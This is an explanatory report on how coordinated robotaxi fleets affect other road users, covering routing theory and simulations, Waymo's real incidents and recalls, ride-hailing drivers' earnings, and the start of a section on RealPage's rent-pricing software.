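In this example, each of the 12,000 loses only three seconds, and total travel time grows by less than 0.01%. Battifarano and Qian designed the network to show that a selfish fleet can increase congestion, so the result isn't evidence of how serious the problem would be in a real city. They also leave open whether there is a limit to how much congestion such a fleet can add.

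### The price of collusion

In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang define a measure of this kind of damage. The *price of collusion* is the total delay when coalitions route their own traffic, divided by the total delay when everyone chooses separately. If several equilibria are possible with coalitions, the ratio uses the worst one. A value above 1 means that coalitions increase total delay, so if their members gain, outsiders lose more. In Battifarano and Qian's example, the ratio is about 1.00008.

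Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the price of collusion is at most 1 on networks that have one origin and one destination and can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. The result holds for any number of coalitions of any size, provided that each extra car on a road adds at least as much delay as the one before. With several origins and destinations, the price can exceed 1 even if each extra car on a road adds the same delay.

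Individual outsiders can lose time even when the price of collusion is low, because it measures only the total. In the three-group example, the same 50 cars helped 950 independents and harmed 12,000. With slightly different numbers of cars, the total could have fallen while the people on the first road still lost time.

The results also depend on what the coalitions are compared with. Huang studied mergers between companies that already had fleets, and found that such a merger can raise total delay even if everyone has the same origin and destination, in one example with only three parallel roads. This is consistent with the reassuring results for parallel roads, which compare coalitions with traffic in which everyone drives separately. A city could therefore have less congestion with two large fleets than with none, and then lose some of the improvement when they merge.

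Huang also shows that mergers never increase total delay if the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic and the network is what he calls well-designed, meaning that the optimal plan never takes cars off any road as total traffic grows. His paper left open whether fleets can do worse than separate drivers on an arbitrary network with one origin and one destination.

Cars that choose routes to minimise everyone's total travel time can still increase it. Yi and Wei found that on one six-road network with a single origin and destination, total travel time rises as the share of such cars grows from zero to about 5%. These cars may take a slow route that no independent driver would choose, to relieve the crowded ones. Independent drivers then change their own routes, and the cars on the slow route can lose more time than the other drivers save.

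Yi and Wei's result holds with or without central control, as long as delays rise at least linearly with traffic. Public-spirited cars reach the same equilibrium whether one planner directs them all or each pursues the common goal separately, because each car's route already accounts for the delay it causes everyone. Central control does matter for a selfish fleet, because separate selfish owners would ignore the delays their cars cause one another.

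### How large a fleet would have to be in a real city

Battifarano and Qian also calculated the smallest selfish fleet that could bring a whole network to its optimum. The fleet had to make up 33% of all vehicles in Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 road links, and 83% in a model of central Pittsburgh with 5,449 links.

The 33% figure for Sioux Falls is the best solution the software found in 24 hours, and a fleet closer to 25% might be enough. The 83% figure for Pittsburgh is an upper bound, so a smaller fleet might also be enough in the model. If the fleet minimised everyone's travel time instead of its own, about 14% of vehicles would be enough in Sioux Falls and 31% in Pittsburgh.

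The researchers placed these fleets where they would do the most good. In the solutions, about 95% of origin-destination pairs in Sioux Falls and about 85% in Pittsburgh have only fleet vehicles or only independent drivers. Half of the Sioux Falls fleet serves 10% of the pairs. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has to drive where its customers want to go.

Battifarano and Qian studied the opposite problem, looking for the largest fleet that would leave the user equilibrium unchanged. In Sioux Falls, they found one with 79% of all vehicles. A fleet less than half that size, with 33% of vehicles, can remove all the waste on the same roads, with the same total traffic and the same selfish objective. One can therefore predict little about a fleet's effect from its citywide share without also knowing which trips it serves.

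### What the reassuring results depend on

The strongest protection for independent drivers in these models is their ability to switch to routes that the fleet leaves. This works best on parallel roads and fails for people who have only one route. Real cities contain both situations. The Pittsburgh model has 4,881 pairs of origins and destinations with overlapping routes, so how a fleet routes one trip can slow people making a different one.

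Independent drivers also have to know what the fleet will do. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I* (2025) analyses a fleet whose operator wants to slow other drivers down. On two identical roads, no stable pattern exists, because drivers avoid the fleet's road and the fleet follows them. The most harmful policy the operator can fix in advance is to put the whole fleet on one road, chosen at random each day.

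On the commuting roads, a hundred company cars that all followed the same daily coin toss would delay each independent driver by about three seconds per trip, even if the independent drivers knew the odds perfectly. That delay is hardly noticeable, but a predictable fleet of the same size could not delay them at all, whatever its objective.

The theory also assumes that the fleet replaces other cars one for one and adds no traffic. But ride-hailing cars drive around empty and stop to pick people up. Battifarano and Qian cite several empirical studies in which ride-hailing increased congestion, and they stress that their own results cover only route choice. A fleet could choose routes that help everyone and still make the roads more crowded by adding traffic.

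Finally, independents have to react fully and correctly, but real drivers may learn slowly or misjudge how long a route takes. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt with human drivers who could no longer adapt once self-driving cars arrived. When 40% of the cars were self-driving and each learned to shorten its own trip, the human drivers' travel time rose by 1.7%.

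## What happens in simulations where human drivers learn slowly and imperfectly?

Independent drivers can cancel out a small fleet's moves only if they notice small differences between the routes and care about nothing but time. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study behind the commuting example, simulates drivers who learn slowly and have preferences beyond saving time. In these simulations, even a small selfish fleet saves time for its own cars and slows everyone else down.

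### How the simulated drivers choose

On day 1, every driver expects the travel times of empty roads, 5 minutes on A and 15 on B. After that, drivers learn only from their own trips, so their estimate for a route they rarely take can be weeks out of date.

Each driver also has a fixed taste for each route, measured in minutes and drawn at random at the start. Drivers add their tastes to their time estimates and pick the route with the lower total. The tastes are strong enough that half of all drivers prefer one route by at least five and a half minutes, on trips that last about fifteen. One day in ten, a driver picks at random instead, and so takes the less attractive route only about one day in twenty, so a driver who dislikes A may need months to learn that it has become quicker.

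The simulation runs for 400 days. Drivers have the first 100 days to settle down, and the next 100 provide a baseline for travel without a fleet. On day 200, the fleet replaces some of the drivers. Traffic then has another 100 days to settle, and the last 100 provide the figures to compare with the baseline.

### Room on the quicker road

Jamróz and colleagues present most of their results as charts, but their model can be solved directly if we assume that every driver estimates travel times accurately. Before the fleet arrives, about 664 drivers take A, a 13.8-minute trip, and 336 take B, a 17.6-minute trip. The gap persists because most of the drivers on B like it enough to accept the extra four minutes.

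The operator has no such tastes, so it sends all hundred of its cars down A. About 66 of the drivers they replaced would have taken A, so it gets 34 more cars. A slows down, but only about 20 independents had a weak enough preference for it to switch to B. In the standard theory, 34 would have switched, offsetting all the extra cars.

The table shows how a selfish fleet changes the average trip, in seconds, compared with the 15.1 minutes that it took before.

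| Fleet share | Part of the fleet on A | Fleet cars | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | −56 | +14 |
| 25% | 71% | −6 | +5 |
| 50% | 60% | +4 | −20 |
| 75% | 59% | −3 | −49 |
| 100% | 60% | −17 | – |

At a share of 10%, the fleet raises the average trip time for everyone by 7 seconds, because it adds more time to other people's trips than it saves on its own. Before the fleet arrived, A was underused only from the point of view of someone choosing a route for themselves. The system optimum has even fewer cars on A, about 597. Drivers who accepted a slower trip on B because they liked that road were unintentionally shortening trips for everyone on A. Their tastes had already cut the average trip from 16.4 minutes at the user equilibrium to 15.1, close to the optimum of 14.8. The small fleet reverses part of that reduction by putting more cars on A.

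A larger selfish fleet delays more of its own cars on A, so it sends more of them to B. In this calculation, at a share of about 31%, it divides its cars the same way as the drivers it replaced, and nobody's travel time changes. Above that share, it sends fewer cars to A than those drivers did, and the independents save time. In the full simulation, where drivers' estimates are often out of date, Jamróz and colleagues put the turning point at around 25%.

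The paper is less clear about how large selfish fleets fare. In one passage, their cars travel more slowly than the drivers they replaced, but in another, both groups gain. The table suggests that both can happen, at different fleet shares, and that the differences are only a few seconds.

### Stronger tastes and lighter traffic

Jamróz and colleagues also varied the strength of drivers' tastes, which they call perception bias. When tastes are weak, the results are much like the theory's: a selfish fleet improves travel times for both groups, the independents gain more, and the effect is clearest for large fleets. When tastes are strong, small fleets gain a lot and independents tend to lose slightly. In the extreme case, travel time hardly affects drivers' choices, and they split evenly between routes A and B. A then takes 10 minutes and B almost 21, so a selfish operator would choose A.

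Whether a driver who takes B is making a mistake depends on what the tastes represent. Someone who enjoys the view along the river loses nothing by spending four more minutes there, but someone who takes B because they wrongly believe A is always jammed wastes that time. The model doesn't distinguish between these two drivers. When Jamróz and colleagues added each driver's tastes to the travel times, they found much the same pattern.

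The amount of traffic matters too. With 250 cars on the roads instead of 1,000, A takes about 6 minutes and B about 15, yet roughly one driver in six still takes B. The fleet sends all its cars down A whatever its size, so independents lose more time as it grows. The loss is still small, about 11 seconds per trip when the fleet has half of the cars.

With 2,600 cars, trips take more than 45 minutes and the fleet makes little difference. Drivers' personal preferences, worth a few minutes of travel time, matter less when the roads are this full, and even perfect central planning would cut the average trip by less than 1% from the user equilibrium. The paper is inconsistent about intermediate traffic levels. According to the main text, fleet cars travel faster than independent cars and their advantage grows with the fleet, but according to a caption they travel more slowly. The caption fits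 the results for 1,000 cars better.

### The other four objectives

The table shows how the results change when the operator puts different weights on the two groups' travel times.

| Objective | Weight on fleet's time | Weight on independents' time | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, independents lose | Independents gain more than the fleet |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, independents gain | Traffic reaches the optimum, with unequal trips |
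| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, independents gain | Very costly for the fleet |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Much like selfish | Traffic swings between the roads and everyone loses |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Much like selfish | Much like malicious |

A small malicious fleet resembles a selfish one because both kinds of operator want their cars on road A, which is the quickest road and also the one where an extra car delays other drivers most. One more car on A delays each of roughly 600 independent drivers by 1.6 seconds, or about 16 minutes in total, while one more on B would delay other drivers by less than 5 minutes in total.

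The two objectives diverge when the fleet is large enough to make road A slower than road B. A malicious operator may then crowd A until the independent drivers leave, and follow them to B. The traffic never settles because drivers need several trips to correct their estimates, while the operator can redirect all its cars overnight.

The altruistic fleet gives no weight to its own passengers' time, so it will send all of them down a jammed road to save independent drivers a little time. When the fleet is large, total travel time across both groups ends up far above the optimum.

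### Coordination or better information?

Jamróz and colleagues attribute the fleet's advantage to five things: it decides collectively, has better information, can predict what people will do, judges routes by their actual travel times, and adapts immediately. However, they never test some of these advantages without the others. Their simulation therefore shows the combined effect of all five, but not how much of it is due to coordination.

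The model can be used to answer part of this question. Suppose the new cars belong to separate owners and each car takes the route that is quicker for itself. These cars have accurate information and no other preferences about routes, but nobody coordinates them. The table compares them with the selfish fleet, again in seconds gained or lost on the average trip.

| Share of the new cars | Coordinated: own trips | Coordinated: independents' trips | Separate: own trips | Separate: independents' trips |
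|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −56 | +14 | −56 | +14 |
| 25% | −6 | +5 | −17 | +37 |
| 50% | +4 | −20 | +73 | +76 |

At 10% the results are identical, because all the cars take A with or without coordination. Coordination therefore causes none of the harm a small selfish fleet does in this model. A hundred commuters who followed a good navigation app and ignored their own preferences would slow the others down just as much.

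At 25%, independents lose 5 seconds per trip when one company coordinates the new cars, compared with 37 seconds when those cars act separately. The company, however, would do better if it let its cars act separately, which is a new case of the merger paradox. When it holds back to spare its own cars on A, some independents move into the space. At 50%, both groups are more than a minute better off with the coordinated fleet than with separate cars.

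Perfect prediction adds little here. Once traffic has settled, the number of independents on A typically varies by about seven cars from day to day, so the operator could do almost as well with yesterday's count. Prediction and speed matter much more to a malicious fleet, which has to keep ahead of people who are trying to avoid it. Such a fleet also depends on coordination, because no separate owner would accept a slower trip just to delay strangers.

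If this model is right, a city that limited fleet size because small fleets caused harm would be targeting the wrong cause. The case for worrying about coordination itself depends on operators having goals other than quick trips.

### When drivers can join the fleet

A fleet operator might want market share. In a further experiment, Jamróz and colleagues let all drivers join or leave the fleet after day 200. Drivers considered switching only if they expected to save more than a minute. Because fleet passengers don't have to drive, the simulation could also count a minute of riding in the fleet as less than a minute of driving.

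The malicious and disruptive fleets generally ended up with the most members, even though they make travel worse, because slowing down independent drivers makes joining more attractive. A selfish fleet that offered no extra comfort typically settled at about 20% of drivers, a size that benefits its cars but harms independent drivers.

In this experiment the operator pursued a fixed objective each day, and its market share was a by-product. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, asked what an operator would do if market share were the goal. They prove several results about which travel times a fleet can promise, and illustrate the danger of pursuing market share with an example of two identical roads, where a trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road and 20 if everyone uses the same one. Ten minutes in a fleet car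 feels like seven to 90% of people and like thirteen to the other 10%, who dislike fleet cars.

If the operator splits traffic evenly, every trip takes 15 minutes, and the reluctant 10% prefer to drive themselves. No fixed plan can persuade them to join, since anyone who leaves the fleet can take the quicker road. But the operator can toss a coin every morning to decide which road gets 90% of all cars, and always send the reluctant passengers down the other, clear road.

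| | Actual trip (minutes) | How long it feels |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant passengers, always on the clear road | 11 | 14.3 |
| Other passengers, always on the crowded road | 19 | 13.3 |
| Anyone who leaves the fleet and has to guess | 11 or 19 | 15 on average |

Nobody wants to leave the fleet, so the operator keeps the whole market, but the average trip now takes 18.2 minutes, 21% longer than with an even split. The delay falls on the people who like the fleet most, because they are the least likely to leave.

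The operator could reach this position in steps. It first splits its cars evenly between the roads, and the 90% join because a 15-minute trip feels like 10.5. It then sends all its cars down one road, chosen at random each day. The remaining drivers still average 15 minutes, but they can no longer tell whether a trip will take 10.5 minutes or 19.5. Finally, the operator promises them the clear road every day, and they value a predictable trip more than they did before it began choosing roads at random.

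Average trip times also understate how much uncertainty harms people who have to be on time. If arriving a minute late is twice as bad as arriving a minute early, a driver whose trip takes 11 minutes on half of days and 19 minutes on the other half should always allow 19 minutes, and will arrive eight minutes early half the time. This would remain the best plan as long as more than a third of days were slow.

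The scheme depends on drivers not knowing which road is clear. If they could find out before setting off, anyone who left the fleet would have an 11-minute trip, and the passengers on the crowded road would immediately want to leave. Live traffic data would weaken the operator's position, although an app can't show a jam before the cars that cause it are on the road. The operator also has to know how each person feels about its cars.

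An operator pursuing market share can also produce efficient traffic. In another of the paper's examples, half the population finds fleet travel as good as driving, and for the other half ten minutes in the fleet feels like eight or less. The operator can permanently assign the first group to the quicker road and the second to the slower one. Nobody gains by leaving the fleet, and traffic is at the system optimum. Random routing becomes useful to the operator when some people dislike its cars.

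### Competition between fleets

When a fleet has a rival, passengers it sends down the crowded road can switch to the other fleet. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulates one or two fleets competing for 200 drivers over 300 days. The two roads are again identical, and every trip takes 10 minutes when traffic splits evenly between them. Attitudes vary, and about 12% of people would rather drive than spend the same time in a given fleet's cars. The operators charge no fares and receive tax money in proportion to their number of users.

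The researchers compared a plain policy, which splits the fleet evenly and lets passengers take turns, with two random ones. The simpler random policy always puts the most reluctant passengers on the clear road. The other calculates how often each passenger must get the clear road in order to stay. In the coin-toss example, a reluctant passenger would stay if given the clear road on about 93% of days, and the operator could give that place to someone else on the other days.

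With a single fleet, the plain policy won the smallest market share and the more refined random policy the largest. With two fleets, random routing did slightly better than the plain policy when the rival used the plain policy, but not necessarily when the rival also randomised. A fleet that stuck to even splits could not keep up with a rival that randomised. Competition therefore did not remove the incentive to make traffic unpredictable, and could force a reluctant operator to randomise too.

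Operators also gained by promising much shorter travel times than they could deliver. Drivers in the simulation trust a fleet less each time a trip takes longer than promised, until their distrust cancels out the exaggeration. The gain faded for a fleet with the plain policy but lasted for fleets with random policies, perhaps because an operator needs many cars before it can make one road much busier than the other.

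As a remedy, Jamróz and colleagues propose changing how the city pays operators. The operator's reward would be

(1 − *μ*) × (market share) + *μ* × (average trip at the system optimum ÷ actual average trip)

where the city chooses *μ* between 0 and 1. At about 0.5, the plain policy became competitive again and randomising no longer paid. This works only where a city controls the operators' income. A robotaxi company that lives on fares would need some other incentive, such as a congestion charge.

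The researchers also ran a small test in SUMO, a program that simulates each vehicle's movements, with 150 cars and two roads that end in stop signs. Random routing again attracted more drivers than the plain policy. In all the main experiments, however, the operators knew each driver's attitude to their fleet. The researchers leave to later work the case where operators have to infer it.

### Cars that learn by trial and error

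The operators described so far know how travel times depend on traffic and can calculate a good plan. A real operator might instead use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different choices and repeats those that work best. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and Varga, 2025) describes a simulated city network in which cars that learn this way replaced a third of the human drivers. The cars cut their own travel times by up to 5%, and they were faster than the human drivers whenever they had self-interested objectives. The effect on the human drivers depended on the cars' objective.

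In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue that city authorities should monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies use. In their experiments, standard algorithms often failed to find the best routes or needed very long training. They see no easy fix. They consider simulated training unreliable because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, and they warn that training on real streets could disrupt traffic while people there adapt unpredictably.

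The simplest test in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) had two routes that cross, where cars on the shorter one give way. Of the seven algorithms that controlled the self-driving cars, some never found the best solution, and others needed the equivalent of several years of daily commuting to find it. The task should have been easy, since on these roads the best plan for everyone is also the best for each car. When departure times varied and human drivers could adapt, the cars failed to find the best solution even after extensive training. They also failed in a model of Ingolstadt, where travel times became unstable.

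These experiments are better evidence about a training method than about central control. Many of the cars learn separately, each from its own travel times, so they are not always a fleet run by one operator with one policy. An operator with a rough formula for travel times would not have to start from nothing. The ICML paper assumes that companies will use this kind of learning but presents no evidence that any of them does.

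Psarou also describes a way to speed up learning. Each self-driving car's reward includes the delay it causes others, which the researchers measure by running the simulation again without that car. In a model of Saint-Arnoult's road network, this reduced total travel time for all traffic and for the self-driving cars as a group, and more than half of those cars had shorter trips. The method needs an extra simulation for every self-driving car at every step of training. On a real road, researchers would have to estimate the delay, because they can't rerun the same traffic with one car removed.

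### What real roads could show

All these results come from theory or simulation, and most come from one research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. None of the studies measures how a real fleet's route choices changed other people's travel times. Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski write that self-driving cars are still too few to influence routing much, even in cities such as Los Angeles and Beijing.

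The group argues that its two-road model probably understates what fleets could do, because real cities offer more routes to exploit and real people are more varied than the simulated ones. It also concedes that the model could overstate it, because real drivers may be better informed and no real operator will know the roads so precisely. The simulations can't show which set of differences matters more.

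The effect would be hard to measure at today's fleet sizes. In the model, independents lose between one and two seconds per trip when the fleet share is 1%, far too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a commute. People have observed other effects of real robotaxis, such as blocked streets and extra traffic from empty cars.

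## What have real robotaxi fleets done to the people around them?

Robotaxis have blocked streets during a power cut, added to a holiday traffic jam and driven into freeway roadworks. Most of these events look like correlated failures, in which many cars running the same software made the same mistake or needed help at the same time. The clearest examples of deliberate coordination are Waymo's decisions to take its cars off the road, which mostly helped other people. Coordination that works as intended may harm human ride-hailing drivers more than these failures do, but so far only theory supports this.

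### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), doesn't give the number of stalled cars.

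The cars are programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before it goes if the situation is unclear. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

This can happen quickly. Suppose 30 employees answer requests from 800 cars, and each answer takes a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car has to wait. But suppose the traffic lights go out and each car needs a new answer after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still give only 30 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every 27 minutes, driving for ten and standing still for 17. At any moment, about 500 of the 800 cars are stationary.

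The trouble in this example comes from hundreds of cars that follow one rule and depend on the same few people. No car misjudges anything, and a single car with the same software would get an answer to its confirmation check within a minute. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

The stalled cars held up other traffic while police and fire crews were directing vehicles by hand, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Waymo mainly blamed the dark traffic lights for the gridlock but acknowledged that its delays had contributed, without estimating by how much.

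Waymo then used its central control to pause the service, direct its cars to pull over and park, and bring them back to their depots in waves. The city had also asked residents to stay off the roads, but each resident had to hear the request and decide whether to follow it.

### The Fourth of July in the Presidio

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, to watch fireworks launched from the bridge. Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the traffic afterwards. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports "dozens", while a witness who filmed the jam counted about 20 and Waymo said "several". Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove some of the stranded cars. The witness heard people say they had been stuck for hours.

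Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 that many people in the area had lost mobile phone service, and that a robotaxi can't get help without a connection. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free a hundred cars at once. No official investigation has confirmed his explanation. If he is right, the event was a correlated failure much like the one in December, and the updates that followed the power cut had not removed the bottleneck.

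The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, blamed the robotaxis more directly. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes his letter to California's transportation secretary, in which he wrote that the robotaxis had stopped in traffic lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Uber also sent the city a letter blaming Waymo, but it competes with Waymo for passengers. Waymo replied that it had served other large events successfully, including the Super Bowl.

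The closed bridge and the crowds would have caused long delays even without robotaxis, and none of these accounts shows how much, if anything, the robotaxis added. The fleet was very concentrated, though, and one Waymo passenger described a long row of Waymos with no ordinary cars among them.

### The freeway ban

The freeway incidents involved only a few cars at a time, but they recurred. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo told NHTSA in a July filing that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The company took its cars off freeways, updated them and began returning them on 25 June.

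The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back.

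California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because of the workers and equipment in construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else too. It had been driving on them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

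On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall that seems to cover all 4,488 of its self-driving cars. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but they put road crews at risk of being hit. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a repair. Its only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways, so passengers lost their freeway trips.

Twelve of the thirteen spring incidents that Waymo described in its filing happened on two days, which suggests that the failures were correlated. Badly placed cones can also fool several human drivers in a row, but a fleet operator should be better able to prevent repeats because it can warn every other car as soon as the first one goes wrong. On 18 May, Waymo did not do this in time to stop seven cars.

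### One fault and one update for every car

When cars share software, a single event can reveal a fault in thousands of them, whereas one human driver's mistake gives no reason to suspect thousands of other drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo changed how its cars operated that same day. The resulting recall covered 3,791 cars, because the same software might have driven any of them into standing water.

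Fewer mistakes therefore count as ordinary error for a fleet than for people. A mistake is specific to one car only if something about that car caused it, such as a damaged sensor. Otherwise, the rest of the fleet would probably have done the same in the same place. On 4 July, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Outsiders can't tell which kind of mistake that was, or which kind the car in the traffic break made.

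An update also reaches every car, and it can work quickly. One Waymo car collided while an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's instructions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo changed how the fleet responds to such directions and completed the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

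But an update can reach every car in a fleet without fixing the problem in any of them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car already had the new software. Robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the supposed fix.

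When an operator has no reliable fix for a problem, it can still switch the service off. Waymos held up traffic during flooding in San Francisco in mid-November. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo paused all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. The pause kept its cars from blocking flooded streets, but every customer in the city lost the service at once.

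### Fewer crashes

Waymo's cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to company figures that Rivers cites. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars share this benefit. The benefit comes mainly from how each car drives, so separately owned cars with the same software should be about as safe.

The crash figures don't include incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a junction for twenty minutes or drives through roadworks without hitting anything. Robotaxis could therefore make a city's streets much safer and still worsen gridlock in an emergency.

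An average isn't enough to answer every question about an individual crash. Two federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Crash rates are also less informative about rare events that affect the whole fleet. If some combination of software and circumstances causes a disaster once every five years on average, a three-year record will contain no such disaster more than half the time. A larger fleet gathers more miles in those three years, which helps measure the rate of ordinary crashes, but it doesn't add years in which a citywide power cut or an earthquake could happen.

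### What happens to ride-hailing drivers

Human ride-hailing drivers compete with robotaxis for passengers, and sometimes they also depend on the company that runs the robotaxis. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that owns driverless cars and also earns a commission from human drivers. The platform is a Stackelberg leader, meaning that it first decides where its own cars go and which customers the human drivers see, and the drivers then go wherever they expect to earn the most.

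The paper's main example is a morning in two regions, a city centre and a residential area. Every customer wants to go to the centre. A driver who stays in the centre can pick up one customer after another, while one who serves the residential area has to return there empty after each trip.

Suppose a city has a centre and a residential area, each with 40 customers an hour, and 30 human drivers. Every drive takes 15 minutes. Ten drivers could serve the centre, but 20 stay there because the trips are convenient enough to justify a 15-minute wait. The other ten serve the residential area, where half of the customers find no car. Every driver makes two trips an hour, so none has a reason to move.

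Now the platform adds one driverless car. In the residential area, the car would serve two more customers an hour. In the centre, it would take four customers an hour from the human drivers, and their queue would grow until two of them left for the residential area. Those two would serve four customers an hour who would otherwise have found no car. The platform therefore gets twice as many extra trips by placing the car in the centre, even though the centre already has too many drivers.

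| Driverless cars in the centre | Human drivers in the centre | Human drivers serving the residential area | Customers served per hour | Trips per human driver per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 64 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 1.33 |

The first five driverless cars push ten human drivers out of the centre but don't reduce any human driver's income. The displaced drivers spend time driving empty instead of waiting. Driving empty is free in this example, but if they had to pay for fuel, they would be worse off. Once all customers have a car, each additional driverless car takes trips from human drivers. With ten driverless cars, each human driver has lost a third of their income.

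The drivers can do much worse if there are fewer of them to begin with. Ten drivers could serve the whole centre without waiting and make four trips an hour each. If the platform added five driverless cars there, the cars would take half of the customers and each human driver's trips would fall to two an hour, but no additional customer would get a ride. If the platform sent the five cars to the residential area instead, the human drivers would keep all their trips and ten more customers an hour would find a car.

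The platform's choice between these options depends on its commission. Suppose each trip costs $10 and the platform keeps a quarter of what human drivers take in. It earns $250 an hour with its cars in the centre and $200 with them in the residential area, so it chooses the centre, which halves the drivers' income. Gao and colleagues show that it would choose the residential area only if its commission were above 50%, and they put Uber's at 20% to 30%. A robotaxi company with no human drivers earns no commission, so it has even less reason to leave the best trips to human drivers.

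The platform can also get drivers to change areas without using its own cars. In some cases, it earns more by hiding a busy area's customers from drivers, because waiting longer there persuades some drivers to serve another area.

The model leaves out several things that matter to real drivers. It holds fares, travel times and demand constant, and in the basic version nobody can quit. Gao and colleagues tested it only on artificial networks, so it is not evidence of what has happened to anyone's pay.

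California's robotaxis give about 51,000 driverless rides a day, which would take about 3,200 human drivers, each making two trips an hour for eight hours. Drivers must have lost less work than that, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. To measure the loss, researchers would need drivers' hourly trips and earnings from before and after robotaxis arrived, along with figures from similar cities that have none.

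The recalls, official statements and news coverage of these incidents contain no documented case of a robotaxi fleet routing itself at other drivers' expense. That is only weak evidence that selfish routing doesn't happen, because delays as small as those in the simulations would go unnoticed.

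## What happens when competing firms let one vendor's software set their prices?

Landlords who use the same pricing software probably charge slightly more than they would if they each set their own rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates the difference at about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, or 1.4% of the rent. The study can't show how the difference came about, and no court has decided whether the landlords or their vendor, RealPage, broke the law.

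### From private records to a recommended rent

RealPage sells three pricing programs: AI Revenue Management, its predecessor YieldStar, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its later settlement with RealPage, describes how the department believes AI Revenue Management and YieldStar worked.

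1. Landlords supply private data. RealPage collects applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the software that landlords use to run their buildings.
2. RealPage trains models on this data. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building, and two others predict how likely current tenants are to renew.
3. The program combines these predictions with data from competing buildings and recommends a rent for each floor plan.
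4. Special rules, called guardrails, sometimes override the models. The department says that they tended to push rents up.
5. The landlord accepts the recommendation or changes it.

How closely the landlords resemble a fleet depends on the last step, when they accept or reject the software's recommended price. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), an analysis by White House economists, reports that the lawsuit alleges that RealPage pressed its clients to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically, and that a manager who wanted to reject one had to give a business reason separately for every floor plan.

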